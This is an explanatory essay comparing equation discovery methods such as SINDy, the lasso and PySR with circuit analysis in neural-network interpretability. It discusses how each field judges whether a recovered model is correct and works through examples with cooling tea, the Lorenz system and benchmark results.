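# What makes a recovered model correct: equation discovery as a template for explaining neural networks

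## What do equation discovery and circuit analysis each try to recover?

Equation discovery methods use measurements of a system to find an equation that governs it, including both the equation's form and the numbers in it. Circuit analysis methods, which belong to the study of how neural networks work inside (mechanistic interpretability), find which parts of a trained network produce a given behaviour and what those parts compute. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), a paper on automated scientific discovery, treats the two as complementary parts of the problem of organising knowledge so that it explains as well as predicts. Both produce a small model of a complicated system, and somebody has to decide whether that model is right. The two fields decide this differently, and it isn't obvious which of the standards used for physical systems make sense for a network.

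### An equation for a cooling cup

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. Take a cup of tea in a room at 20 °C. Its state is a single number, the temperature $T$, and to a good approximation the rule is Newton's law of cooling:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - 20)$$

The left side is the rate at which the temperature changes, and $k$ measures how quickly this cup loses heat. This is a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its own rate of change. With $k = 0.05$ per minute, tea at 80 °C loses 3 degrees a minute and tea at 50 °C loses 1.5.

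Now suppose nobody knows the law. An experimenter can record the temperature every few seconds, estimate the rate of change from successive readings, and look for a function that gives the rate at each temperature. The two points above suggest the straight line $dT/dt = 1 - 0.05\,T$, but many other curves also pass through them, so the experimenter needs more readings and a list of functions to choose from. This list, called the candidate library, might contain $1$, $T$, $T^2$, $T^3$ and $\sin T$. The experimenter discovers that only $1$ and $T$ have non-zero coefficients, and these two terms are the support of the equation. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) writes the general problem as $d\mathbf{x}/dt = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ lists all the state variables, and uses sparse regression to search for the fewest terms that fit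 the data.

The equation is more useful than a curve fitted to the readings. The curve $T = 20 + 60e^{-0.05t}$ describes one cup that started at 80 °C, while the equation also covers a cup that starts at 5 °C and warms up. Brunton and colleagues draw the same contrast between Kepler, who fitted ellipses to the planets, and Newton, whose dynamics also cover bodies pushed off course. The tea equation's constant term, 1, is 0.05 times the room temperature, but data from a room that stays at 20 °C can't show this. Finding it requires measurements in a room at a different temperature.

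### A circuit in a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists, and from the final one the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

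$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h$ holds the current lists for all positions in the text. The attention term is a sum over several attention heads. Each head moves information between positions by computing how relevant the other positions are to the present one and adding in a mixture of what they hold, weighted by relevance. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer applies the same nonlinear function to every position separately. Training fixes the network's parameters, whereas its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. Because every component adds its output to a shared running total, any later component can use the output of any earlier one. A connection here means one such route between components.

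The additions also make it easy to remove a component. Ablation replaces a component's signal with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and the researcher then checks how the output changes. A small change suggests that the component did not matter for that behaviour, or that another component made up for the loss.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is proposed to produce a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph that contains at least one path from inputs to outputs. The standard example is a pair of attention heads. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Okafor" and later repeats "Ada". A head in an early layer has tagged each position with the token that precedes it. A head in a later layer attends to the position tagged "Ada", which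 holds "Okafor", and copies "Okafor" forward as the prediction.

That claim has two parts, which Méloux and colleagues call the "where" (these two heads) and the "what" (find the earlier occurrence, copy its successor). Circuit scores commonly test only the "where", by checking whether the chosen components reproduce the whole network's output on their own. Identifying the right heads without explaining what they do is like identifying the right variables without finding the equation that relates them.

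### A common frame

The control theorist Lennart Ljung supplies a vocabulary that fits both tasks. System identification, his field, builds models of dynamic systems from recorded inputs and outputs. Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, writes the choice of a model as

$$\hat m = \arg\min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big[\, F(m, Z) + h(C(m), N) \,\big]$$

The chosen model is the one in the candidate class $\mathcal{M}$ with the smallest sum of two penalties. $F$ measures how badly the model fits the data $Z$, and $h$ grows with the model's complexity $C$, taking into account the number of data points $N$. The engineer then validates the model on fresh data. Pillonetto, Aravkin and colleagues (2023), in *Deep networks for system identification*, stress that this process is usually a loop, since the model often fails validation and the engineer has to go back and choose a different class.

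| | Equation discovery | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Target system | A physical process, such as the cooling cup | A trained network performing one behaviour |
| Candidate models | Equations built from a library or from basic operations | Subgraphs of the network, ideally with an account of what each part computes |
| Evidence | Measurements, and experiments where they are possible | Activations on chosen inputs, and ablations |
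| Fit score | Error in predicted rates or trajectories | Faithfulness: how closely the circuit reproduces the network's output |
| Complexity score | Number of terms or operations | Number of components or connections |
| Test of success | Prediction of new data, or agreement with a known equation | Agreement on new inputs, or with a circuit already accepted as the right answer |

The last row doesn't show a disagreement over whether a model should match the true equation or only predict new data. Ljung is content with prediction. He calls the "true description" of a system a convenient abstraction and advises that "we should thus not strive for the truth, but for reasonable approximations". Brunton and colleagues want to find the governing equations themselves. Unlike researchers looking for an unknown equation, circuit researchers already have a true description of their system, because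 the network's parameters specify everything it does, and they are trying to compress it.

### Where a network is unlike a cup

Researchers who study neural networks have much better access to their subject than those who study physical systems. Thermometer readings are noisy, and estimating rates of change from them amplifies the noise, so Brunton and colleagues have to clean up their derivatives before fitting a model. Researchers studying a transformer don't need this step. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that they can record every neuron's response to arbitrarily many inputs. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026), on how brains combine the senses, calls artificial networks "fully observable" and "fully malleable", which allows experiments that no one could do on living tissue.

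Some uncertainty remains even without noise. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a network as a deterministic causal model, in which the input and the intervention determine every activation. The uncertainty comes from sampling inputs and interventions, and how they are sampled is part of the claim. In one of Asiaee's examples, a test swaps each internal variable of a proposed explanation, with probability $p$, for its value on another input. The test is much milder at $p = 0.1$ than at $p = 0.5$, so a score reported without $p$ means little.

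Access to a system's internals can help distinguish mechanisms that produce the same behavior. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs a recurrent network, whose signals loop back, and a feed-forward chain, whose signals only move onward, that respond identically to every input at a given delay. On a measure of how integrated a system's parts are, the recurrent network scores 0.28 bits and the chain scores zero. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell the two apart, however many are run. A physicist who cannot observe some of a system's variables may be unable to distinguish such mechanisms, while a researcher who can inspect the inside of a network has a way to do so.

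Equation discovery, however, has the advantage that its variables usually already have a meaning. Temperature, for example, was a familiar quantity long before anyone fitted an equation to it. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) observes that equation discovery typically takes its variables as given, although much of the insight lies in those variables. A network's neurons come without labels, and many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other shapes in the space of activations that each correspond to a single concept. Barez and colleagues warn that some of the concepts a network uses may have no natural human description.

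The choice of variables also determines whether there is a short equation to find. Two cups of tea that cool at different rates in the same room obey two separate equations, each with a constant and one temperature. If the experimenter records only the sum and the difference of the two temperatures, each equation needs both variables, so the equations are less sparse even though the tea cools in the same way.

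Equation discovery and circuit analysis also both expect a short answer to exist. Brunton and colleagues rely on the claim that the equations for most physical systems have only a few relevant terms, which centuries of physics support. Ljung calls "Nature is Simple" a prejudice, though a useful one, since a modeller without any prejudice ends up fitting the noise. According to Méloux and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability similarly assumes that an algorithm simpler than the network explains its behaviour and that a sparse subset of the network executes it. The support they cite comes largely from pruning, in which researchers delete much of a network and find that it still works. That is decent evidence that a few parts of a network can produce its behaviour, but much weaker evidence that what those parts do can be described briefly, because a thousand surviving neurons might still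 implement a thousand special cases. Ordinary training rewards accurate output, with no direct reward for being easy to describe. Barez and colleagues say that interpretability's core hypotheses about how networks represent and compute are not yet rigorously proven.

### The law of the world and the network's computation

When a network learns from physical data, we can try to recover the law the data follow or the procedure the network uses to predict them. The two are easy to confuse. A network that predicts the temperature of tea one minute ahead might estimate the rate of cooling and take a small step forward in time, multiply the gap between tea and room temperature by 0.951 (which gives the exact answer for a cooling constant of $k = 0.05$), or interpolate in a large stored table of temperatures from earlier cups. A formula fitted to the network's predictions would come out much the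 same in all three cases, so it would describe how the tea cools but not show which procedure the network uses.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied a real case of this, the harmonic oscillator, which describes a mass on a spring or a gently swinging pendulum:

$$\ddot{x} + 2\gamma\dot{x} + \omega_0^2 x = 0$$

Here $x$ is the displacement, $\gamma$ the damping and $\omega_0$ the natural frequency. The equation doesn't specify how to compute the next state from the current one, and several numerical methods can do this. Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 small transformers of different sizes on undamped oscillators, then searched the activations for the intermediate quantities that three of these methods would need. They also overwrote activations with values rebuilt from those quantities. The best match was the matrix exponential method, which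 multiplies the current position and velocity by a single 2×2 matrix. When the overwriting used this method's quantities, 18 of the 25 models still did better than guessing, and the other two methods did worse by an order of magnitude. The researchers conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential method, perhaps alongside others. The evidence was much weaker for damped oscillators, so the result may not generalize far.

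The mismatch between law and network can be much larger. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output gravitational forces, and used symbolic regression, a search over formulas, to summarise its outputs. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass, and not on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time. The incorrect formulas summarise what a retrained network does on a new task, so they do not show how the original network predicted orbits so well.

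Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer a partial answer from a simplified version of the problem. They varied how many past positions the transformer could see, then applied linear probes, which are regressions that predict a chosen quantity from the activations. With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the parameters of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, to about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The orbits obeyed the same law throughout, but the networks appear to have computed different things. The ellipse-fitting network also made better long-range predictions.

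A probe shows that a quantity is present in the activations, not that the network uses it, and the score of 0.9 for the "wrong" quantity suggests that a probe can score highly even on a quantity the network doesn't use. Liu and colleagues report no overwriting experiment like the one on oscillators. Still, the reversal would be hard to explain if both networks worked in the same way. If an analyst concluded that the long-context network uses Newton's inverse-square law, a physics textbook would confirm that the formula describes the planets, but the analyst would probably still be wrong about the network.

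## How does sparse regression find an equation, and when has it found the right terms?

Sparse regression searches for the physical law itself by selecting an equation's terms from a library of candidates. Anyone who already knows the true equation can check a recovered one by comparing the terms in the two equations. The best-known method of this kind is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2015.

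### Seven terms out of 168

Their showcase was the Lorenz system, a drastically simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

$$\dot x = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot y = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot z = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The system is chaotic, so two trajectories that start almost together soon separate, and even a nearly perfect equation gives poor long-range forecasts. It therefore helps to check the equation itself as well as its predictions.

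SINDy starts from measurements of $x$, $y$ and $z$, taken here at about 100,000 points in time, 0.001 time units apart. It also needs each variable's rate of change at each point, which the experimenter can estimate from neighbouring readings. For $x$, one estimate is $(x_{\ell+1} - x_{\ell-1})/2\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between readings.

Next comes the candidate library. Brunton and colleagues used every product of powers of $x$, $y$ and $z$ up to total degree five, which makes 56 candidates, counting the constant. Evaluating each candidate at every measured time gives one column of a large matrix $\Theta(\mathbf X)$, and the problem becomes

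$$\dot{\mathbf X} = \Theta(\mathbf X)\,\Xi$$

where $\Xi$ holds the unknown coefficients. Each of the three equations has its own coefficient for each candidate, so there are 168 in total. Multiplying out the brackets in the Lorenz equations shows that only seven are truly non-zero: two in the first equation, three in the second and two in the third.

Ordinary least squares, which minimizes the total squared error, usually makes all 168 coefficients non-zero, because small amounts of irrelevant terms help fit the noise. SINDy therefore sets every coefficient below a cutoff $\lambda$ to zero and fits the remaining terms again. The deleted terms had accounted for part of the data, so refitting changes the remaining coefficients, and some may now fall below the cutoff. The algorithm repeats these two steps until the list of terms stops changing. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter equation, and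 the experimenter can choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on data held back from the fit.

On the Lorenz data, SINDy returned the seven correct terms and no others, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values. This was an impressive result in 2015, but the conditions were favorable because Brunton and colleagues added noise only to the rates and left the measurements of $x$, $y$ and $z$ clean. When they added too much noise, SINDy chose wrong terms before its coefficients became very inaccurate. In another of their examples, a standard model of how oscillations begin, SINDy found the right terms from noisy data but got the cubic coefficients wrong by almost 8%. An equation can therefore have the right terms but inaccurate coefficients, or include a few terms that don't belong even though most of its coefficients are accurate.

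### Scoring the terms and the numbers

Suppose SINDy returns eight terms for the Lorenz system, which has seven. Six of the returned terms are true, two are spurious, and one true term is missing. Precision, the share of returned terms that are true, is 6/8 = 0.75. Recall, the share of true terms that were returned, is 6/7 ≈ 0.86. Exact recovery is 1 if the returned terms are exactly the true ones and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.

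Plain accuracy looks much better. It counts every correct decision, including each decision to leave a term out:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN} = \frac{6 + 159}{168} \approx 0.98$$

$TP$ counts the true terms the method kept, $TN$ the false terms it left out, $FP$ the false terms it kept and $FN$ the true terms it left out. Almost all the correct decisions are rejections of the 159 absent terms that were easy to reject. An empty model, which predicts that nothing changes, would get 161 of the 168 decisions right and score 0.96. For the same mistakes, accuracy also rises with the size of the library. With polynomials only up to degree two, there are 30 coefficients, and the same three mistakes would give an accuracy of 0.90.

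A method can judge most terms correctly and still usually get the whole equation wrong. If each of 168 decisions about terms had an independent 98% chance of being correct, all of them would be correct only about 3% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates how large the gap can be.

None of these scores looks at the size of the coefficients. For that, Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos*, use the normalised coefficient error

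$$E_{\text{coef}} = \frac{\lVert \xi_{\text{true}} - \xi_{\text{found}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \xi_{\text{true}} \rVert_2}$$

This is the distance between the true and recovered lists of coefficients, divided by the length of the true list, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. For the Lorenz system, the true list has a length of about 31.5, mostly because of the coefficient of 28.

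Two models show how this can disagree with exact recovery. The first is the eight-term model, with the $-y$ in the second equation missing, coefficients of 0.1 on the two spurious terms, and the other six terms exact. The second has exactly the right seven terms but uses 26 where the true value is 28.

| Recovered Lorenz model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Exact recovery | Coefficient error |
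|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight terms, six right | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0 | 3.2% |
| Seven right terms, 26 in place of 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.3% |
| No terms | undefined | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 100% |

The model with the wrong structure has half the coefficient error of the model with the right structure. Coefficient error also does not account for the size of the term each coefficient multiplies. When $x = 10$, a spurious $0.1x$ adds 1 to the rate and a spurious $0.1x^5$ adds 10,000, yet both add the same amount to the coefficient error.

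Which score to use depends on the purpose. A small spurious term may not matter for forecasting, but it matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know whether two quantities interact at all. Precision and recall are the most informative pair for that question, because they distinguish false interactions from missed ones.

### When the regression chooses wrong terms

The most common problem is that two or more library terms look almost alike on the available data. Suppose the experimenter with the cup of tea records it only while it cools from 51 °C to 49 °C. Over that range, $T^2$ is almost exactly $100T - 2500$, so the true law, $1 - 0.05\,T$, and a false one, $-0.25 - 0.0005\,T^2$, predict rates that differ by at most 0.0005 degrees a minute. Both have two terms, so we can't use parsimony to choose between them. But at 80 °C they predict cooling at 3 and 3.45 degrees a minute, so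 readings over a wider range would distinguish them. Whether the data can distinguish two laws is a separate question from how well the algorithm works.

Near-duplicates of this kind are called collinear terms. *AutoSINDy* (2026) calls them the main cause of unstable coefficients in sparse regression. If two columns have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of their least-squares coefficients is about 50 times as large as for uncorrelated columns, so a little noise can push a true coefficient below the cutoff or a false one above it. Brunton and colleagues ran into this problem with a system of three linear equations, which SINDy identified correctly using polynomials up to degree two or three. Expanding the library to include terms of degree four and five made it fail, because combinations of decaying exponentials can closely match an exponential with a different rate of decay.

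*AutoSINDy* handles collinearity by considering candidate terms from simplest to most complex and rejecting any that correlate too strongly with one it has already accepted. This makes the regression more stable, but it assumes that the simpler of two strongly correlated terms is the true one. If the more complex term is the true one, the procedure rejects it before the regression begins.

The cutoff causes another problem, because the size of a coefficient depends on the scale of the term it multiplies. The coefficient of $T^2$ in the false tea law is only 0.0005, but at 50 °C that term contributes 1.25 degrees a minute. A cutoff of 0.01 would delete the term, which is right here only because the tea doesn't obey that law. *AC-SINDy* (Racioppo, 2026) gives this dependence on scale as a reason not to treat a coefficient's size as its importance. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics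 for Rapid Model Recovery* (Quade, Abel and colleagues, 2018) rescales every library column to the same variance before choosing terms, then refits the chosen terms in their original units.

Statisticians have a precise account of when lookalike terms cause errors, though it applies to a different method, the lasso. Instead of deleting small coefficients in rounds, the lasso minimises

$$\lVert \dot{\mathbf x} - \Theta\xi \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\xi_i|$$

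where the second part penalises the total size of the coefficients and drives many of them to exactly zero. The lasso selects the right terms reliably only under the irrepresentability condition. In words: take any false column of the library and write it, as nearly as possible, as a combination of the true columns; the absolute weights in that combination must add up to less than 1. Tod, Both and Kusters (2021), in *Sparsistent Model Discovery*, give it in symbols as

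$$\max_j \left\lVert (\Theta_T^\top \Theta_T)^{-1}\Theta_T^\top \Theta_{F,j} \right\rVert_1 < 1 - \eta \quad \text{for some } \eta > 0$$

Here $\Theta_T$ contains the true columns and $\Theta_{F,j}$ is the $j$-th false one.

An example shows where the limit of 1 comes from. Let the true equation be $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, and let $f$ be a false term that almost exactly equals $0.8\,\theta_1 + 0.6\,\theta_2$, whose weights add up to 1.4. The alternative equation $f + 0.2\,\theta_1 + 0.4\,\theta_2$ fits almost as well as the true one. Its coefficients total 1.6, while the true equation's total 2, so the lasso's penalty is lower for the equation with the false term.

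*On Consistency of Signature Using Lasso* (2023) recounts a 2006 proof by Zhao and Yu that, for the lasso, the condition is sufficient and almost necessary for recovering the correct signs of the coefficients, including which are zero. On its own, according to *Constraints and Conditions* (2016), the condition guarantees only that the lasso selects no false terms. The lasso also finds every true term only if the true coefficients are not too small compared with $\lambda$.

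Tod and colleagues checked whether real equation-discovery problems satisfy the condition, and found that some don't, even without noise. They took an exact solution of the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow-water waves,

$$u_t = -6uu_x - u_{xxx}$$

where $u$ is the height of the wave and subscripts mean derivatives in time or space. In their library of 12 terms, the false term $u_x$ correlated strongly with the true term $uu_x$, and the sum that must stay below 1 came to 1.69. The lasso selected $u_x$ at every value of $\lambda$ they tried. A variant called the adaptive lasso, which penalises a term more heavily if a preliminary fit gives it a small coefficient, brought the sum down to nearly zero and could find the right equation.

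That remedy is sensitive to noise. On another wave equation, the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the adaptive lasso's sum was 0.007 on clean data and 1.77 after Tod and colleagues added 1% noise. They then randomised the penalties, repeated the fit many times and kept only the terms that appeared in at least 90% of the runs, which recovered the true terms. This procedure, called stability selection, gives an upper bound on the expected number of false terms. It is one of the few checks here that do not require knowing the true equation, but the bound in this example was two expected false terms, which is far from guaranteeing that the equation is right.

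The irrepresentability condition doesn't apply to SINDy's thresholding. If the data are noise-free and no library column is an exact combination of others, the first least-squares fit already gives the true coefficients. Another approach is to compare every possible subset of terms. *Best subset selection is robust against design dependence* (2020) found that this generally selects terms better than the lasso does, apart from some corner cases. But a single Lorenz equation with 56 candidate terms has about 72 quadrillion subsets, so practical methods need shortcuts.

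Noise harms the fit mainly by making the estimated rates less accurate. Suppose the tea is at 50 °C, cooling at 1.5 degrees a minute, and the experimenter reads the thermometer every six seconds. The temperature falls by 0.3 degrees between the reading before a given moment and the reading after it. If those two readings are each wrong by 0.1 degrees in opposite directions, the estimated rate is wrong by 1 degree a minute. Taking readings closer together makes this error larger. The problem is worse for equations that also involve derivatives in space, because each further derivative amplifies the noise again.

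Weak SINDy avoids differentiating the data. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a smooth function $\varphi$ that is zero at both ends of a time interval, and integrates:

$$-\int \dot\varphi\, x \, dt = \sum_j \xi_j \int \varphi\, \theta_j(x)\, dt$$

Integration by parts moves the derivative from $x$ to $\varphi$, which the experimenter chose and can differentiate exactly. The regression then uses the integrals, which average out much of the noise.

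No treatment of noise helps if the library lacks the right term. Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton (2020), in *SINDy-PI*, use a standard model of an enzyme reaction:

$$\dot x = 0.6 - \frac{1.5\,x}{0.3 + x}$$

No finite sum of powers of $x$ equals this fraction, so a polynomial library can only approximate it. Ordinary SINDy will still return an equation, and over a narrow range of $x$ it may fit well. Multiplying through by the denominator gives

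$$x\dot x = 0.18 - 0.9\,x - 0.3\,\dot x$$

which is sparse again, provided the library includes terms that contain $\dot x$. SINDy-PI tries each candidate in turn on the left-hand side. If a candidate isn't part of the true equation, the fit tends to be both inaccurate and full of terms, whereas each correct candidate gives a short, accurate equation. The short equations should all be rearrangements of one another, so the experimenter can check them against each other without knowing the truth in advance.

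Polynomial libraries grow very quickly, so including every imaginable term is impractical. At degree five, going from three variables to ten increases the number of candidate terms from 56 to 3,003, and many of the new ones will be collinear.

### What the comparisons found

Amaral, Grapiglia and Oishi (2026), in *Robust Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics via Least Trimmed Squares*, report both accuracy and exact recovery, and the two measures give very different impressions. They simulated the Lorenz system, an epidemic model and a predator-prey model. In each simulation, they corrupted 2.5% to 20% of the readings with noise that was 2.5% to 20% of the variable's typical size. They ran 100 trials for each of the 64 combinations of these two settings, which gave 6,400 corrupted trajectories per system.

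One study compared standard SINDy with two other methods. Ensemble SINDy fits many models to random samples of the data and keeps the terms that appear often enough. The study's own method discards the worst-fitting readings before running SINDy. Ensemble SINDy had moderate to high accuracy nearly everywhere, but under most conditions it rarely recovered the exact equation. Standard SINDy recovered the exact equation at moderate rates when there was little corruption, but with more corruption its success rate was often near zero. The new method stayed close to perfect on the epidemic model and did well on the other two models.

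With the libraries Amaral and colleagues list, a model with no terms would have an accuracy of about 0.78 on the epidemic and predator–prey systems and 0.85 on the Lorenz system, so "moderate" accuracy may be little better than returning no terms at all. The new method's lead also depended on favourable conditions. Amaral and colleagues gave it the true percentage of corrupted readings and, for each system, used a cutoff below the smallest true coefficient. They ran ensemble SINDy with its default settings. An experimenter studying an unknown system would not know the percentage of corrupted readings or the smallest coefficient, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the gap between their scores suggests.

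Kaptanoglu and colleagues deliberately left out recovery rates when they tested SINDy on 70 chaotic systems. They argued that a small error in the list of terms may come from noise, imperfect tuning or an optimiser that stopped early, and that penalising large coefficient errors more than small ones is often useful. Under an all-or-nothing score, a stray term with a coefficient of 0.001 counts as much as a missing term with a coefficient of 28. This is a reasonable objection to using exact recovery alone, but not to reporting it alongside coefficient error.

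The study tested the fitting algorithms separately from the choice of library. All 70 systems have polynomial equations of degree four or less, and the library contained every polynomial term up to degree four, so the right terms were always available. Each system had five training trajectories of 1,000 points. On clean data, every algorithm except the lasso regularly got coefficient errors below 1%. SINDy's original thresholding performed well compared with newer algorithms, and weak SINDy recovered the coefficients best, even without added noise. Neither the length of the true equation nor how chaotic the system was made much difference to the errors.

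With 1% noise the results were worse. Standard SINDy produced only a few models whose predicted rates were within 10% of the true ones, and eight of its models could not generate any new trajectory that stayed bounded or resembled the real system. Even the results on clean data don't establish how often SINDy found the right terms. In the Lorenz system, a model with nine spurious terms, each with a coefficient of 0.1, would still have a coefficient error below 1%. The choice of score may also have affected the ranking. An exact search algorithm called MIOSR looked much stronger in an earlier study, and Kaptanoglu and colleagues suggest this could be because that study focused on how many true terms each method found.

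Results were less favorable in a broader and stricter test. *MDBench*, by Ziaei Bideh, Georgievska and Gryak, compared 12 methods, including several relatives of SINDy, on 63 systems of ordinary differential equations (which describe change in time only) and 14 partial differential equations (which also involve space). It tested every method on clean data and at four noise levels, from 1% to about 32%. A method succeeded on an equation if it returned all the right terms, no others, and every coefficient within 5% of its true value. Brunton and colleagues' oscillation model, with its 8% errors, would have failed this test.

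On clean data, Weak SINDy, its ensemble version and PySR, a program that searches freely over formulas, each recovered the same six of the 14 partial differential equations, and no method recovered any of the other eight. The tables in the extended version, *MDBench* (2025), show that PySR recovered 14 of the 63 systems of ordinary differential equations, the most of any method, and SINDy recovered 10. No method recovered the Lorenz system with its standard chaotic parameters, although SINDy had succeeded on it a decade earlier with about 100,000 closely spaced samples.

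Some of these failures are weak evidence about how well the methods choose terms. For instance, MDBench includes Gompertz's law of tumour growth, which contains a logarithm, and SINDy's library had no logarithms. Such failures still matter because someone studying an unknown system can't know whether the library contains the right terms. MDBench is closer to that situation than the chaos benchmark, which tests SINDy with a library that already contains them.

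MDBench also contains wrong equations that predict well. Its simplest partial differential equation describes a shape drifting at constant speed and has a single term on its right-hand side. A Bayesian relative of SINDy predicted the rates of change with a normalised squared error of around one in a million, but its formula contained 21 symbols and operations and did not qualify even as a near miss. On a simulated flow of liquid through a channel, PySR reached an error of around one in a thousand with a formula that, according to Ziaei Bideh and colleagues, does not capture the true dynamics. They found no established measure that detects such failures automatically, so they compared the recovered ordinary differential equations with the true ones by hand.

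## When has symbolic regression found the right formula?

SINDy could not find Gompertz's law because its library had no logarithms. Symbolic regression instead builds its own terms from basic operations such as addition, multiplication and the exponential, so the number of candidate formulas is enormous. Results are also harder to check, because the same law can be written in many forms and there is no shared list of terms to compare. Successive benchmarks have also used different standards. Some score whether the result matches the true formula, and others score only how well it predicts.

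### Searching over expression trees

A symbolic regression program stores each formula as an expression tree. In the tree for the tea formula, $T = 20 + 60e^{-0.05t}$, the root is the plus sign. One branch is the number 20. The other multiplies 60 by an exponential, whose exponent is −0.05 multiplied by $t$. The tree has eight nodes: three constants, one variable, one addition, two multiplications and one exponential.

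*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes how PySR searches over such trees. It starts with several populations of random formulas, which evolve separately. At each step, PySR draws a small sample from one population, picks a formula that fits well and makes an altered copy. A mutation changes a single tree, for instance by replacing addition with multiplication, adjusting a constant, inserting an operation or deleting a branch. A crossover swaps branches between two trees. The altered copies replace existing formulas, so each population gradually fills with descendants of the formulas that fit well.

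After many such steps, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically, so that $2t + 3t$ becomes $5t$. It then fits the constants with a numerical optimiser, because random changes are reasonable for trying out shapes but very slow to arrive at a value like −0.05. Finally, PySR updates its record of the best formula at each level of complexity, copies some good formulas between populations, and starts again.

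Complexity here means the number of nodes. According to PySR's *Features and Options*, every operator, constant and occurrence of a variable counts as 1 by default, but users can set their own weights, for example by making an exponential count as 3. A formula's complexity therefore depends partly on what the user considers simple. The search also penalises sizes that are already common in the population, which stops the population from filling up with formulas of one size.

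### Choosing one formula from the front

PySR's record approximates a Pareto front, the set of formulas that no other formula beats on both error and complexity. Suppose an experimenter follows a cooling cup for 40 minutes with a thermometer that is typically off by 0.2 degrees. The search may use addition, subtraction, multiplication and exponentials, but not one exponential inside another. With these invented readings, the front might include:

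| Formula for $T$ | Complexity | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45.9$ | 1 | 210.7 | 0 |
| $65.9 - t$ | 3 | 19.2 | 1.20 |
| $70.3 - 1.22t$ | 5 | 12.9 | 0.20 |
| $76.2e^{-0.028t}$ | 6 | 2.52 | 1.63 |
| $20 + 60e^{-0.05t}$ | 8 | 0.0400 | 2.07 |
| $20.25 + 59.8e^{-0.0503t} - 0.003t$ | 12 | 0.0398 | 0.001 |

The score measures how much each extra node improves the fit over the previous formula on the front:

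$$\text{score}_i = -\frac{\ln E_i - \ln E_{i-1}}{C_i - C_{i-1}}$$

where $E$ is the error and $C$ the complexity. PySR's default rule discards every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest one and picks the highest score among the rest. Only the last two rows pass the error limit here, and the true law has the higher score. Choosing by error alone would have selected the last row, whose extra term only fits noise in the thermometer.

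The rule is less reliable with a worse thermometer. If the typical error were 3 degrees, every squared error in the table would rise by about 9. The formula $76.2e^{-0.028t}$ would then have a squared error of about 11.5, close enough to the true law's 9.0 to pass the limit, and its score would be 0.64, against 0.12 for the true law. PySR would pick it even though it has the tea cooling towards 0 °C in a 20 °C room. The right formula would still be on the front, so whether the search found it depends on whether we count every formula on the front or only the one PySR picks.

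Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, object more generally that a front doesn't settle the scientific question, because several formulas may fit about equally well while implying different mechanisms. Their own method ranks its candidates by a mixture of error and size but reports all of them to the user. (Whether shorter formulas are more likely to be true is a separate matter.)

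### What counts as the right formula

Machine learning usually judges a model by its prediction error on held-out data, but a wrong formula can pass this test. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a pair of formulas. Suppose the true formula is $x^2 + \log x$ and the program returns $x^2$. At $x = 100$ the true value is about 10,004.6 and the prediction is 10,000, so noise of even 1% hides the difference. Even without noise, $x^2$ has an $R^2$ of about 0.9999994 on test points spaced evenly between 50 and 150. Yet the logarithm may be the discovery that matters, and it dominates near zero. At $x = 0.01$ the true value is about −4.6 and the prediction is 0.0001. Test points near zero would expose the mistake, but an experimenter who doesn't suspect a logarithm has no particular reason to measure there.

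Symbolic equivalence is much stricter. Two formulas are equivalent if you can turn one into the other with algebra. Kahlmeyer and colleagues relax this slightly, counting a formula $g$ as a recovery of the true formula $f$ if $g = f + c$ for some constant $c$, or $g = cf$ for some nonzero constant $c$.

By this definition, $60e^{-0.05t}$ recovers the tea formula even though it omits the room temperature. A formula with the right shape but a decay rate of 0.0505 does not, because neither its difference from the tea formula nor its ratio to it is constant.

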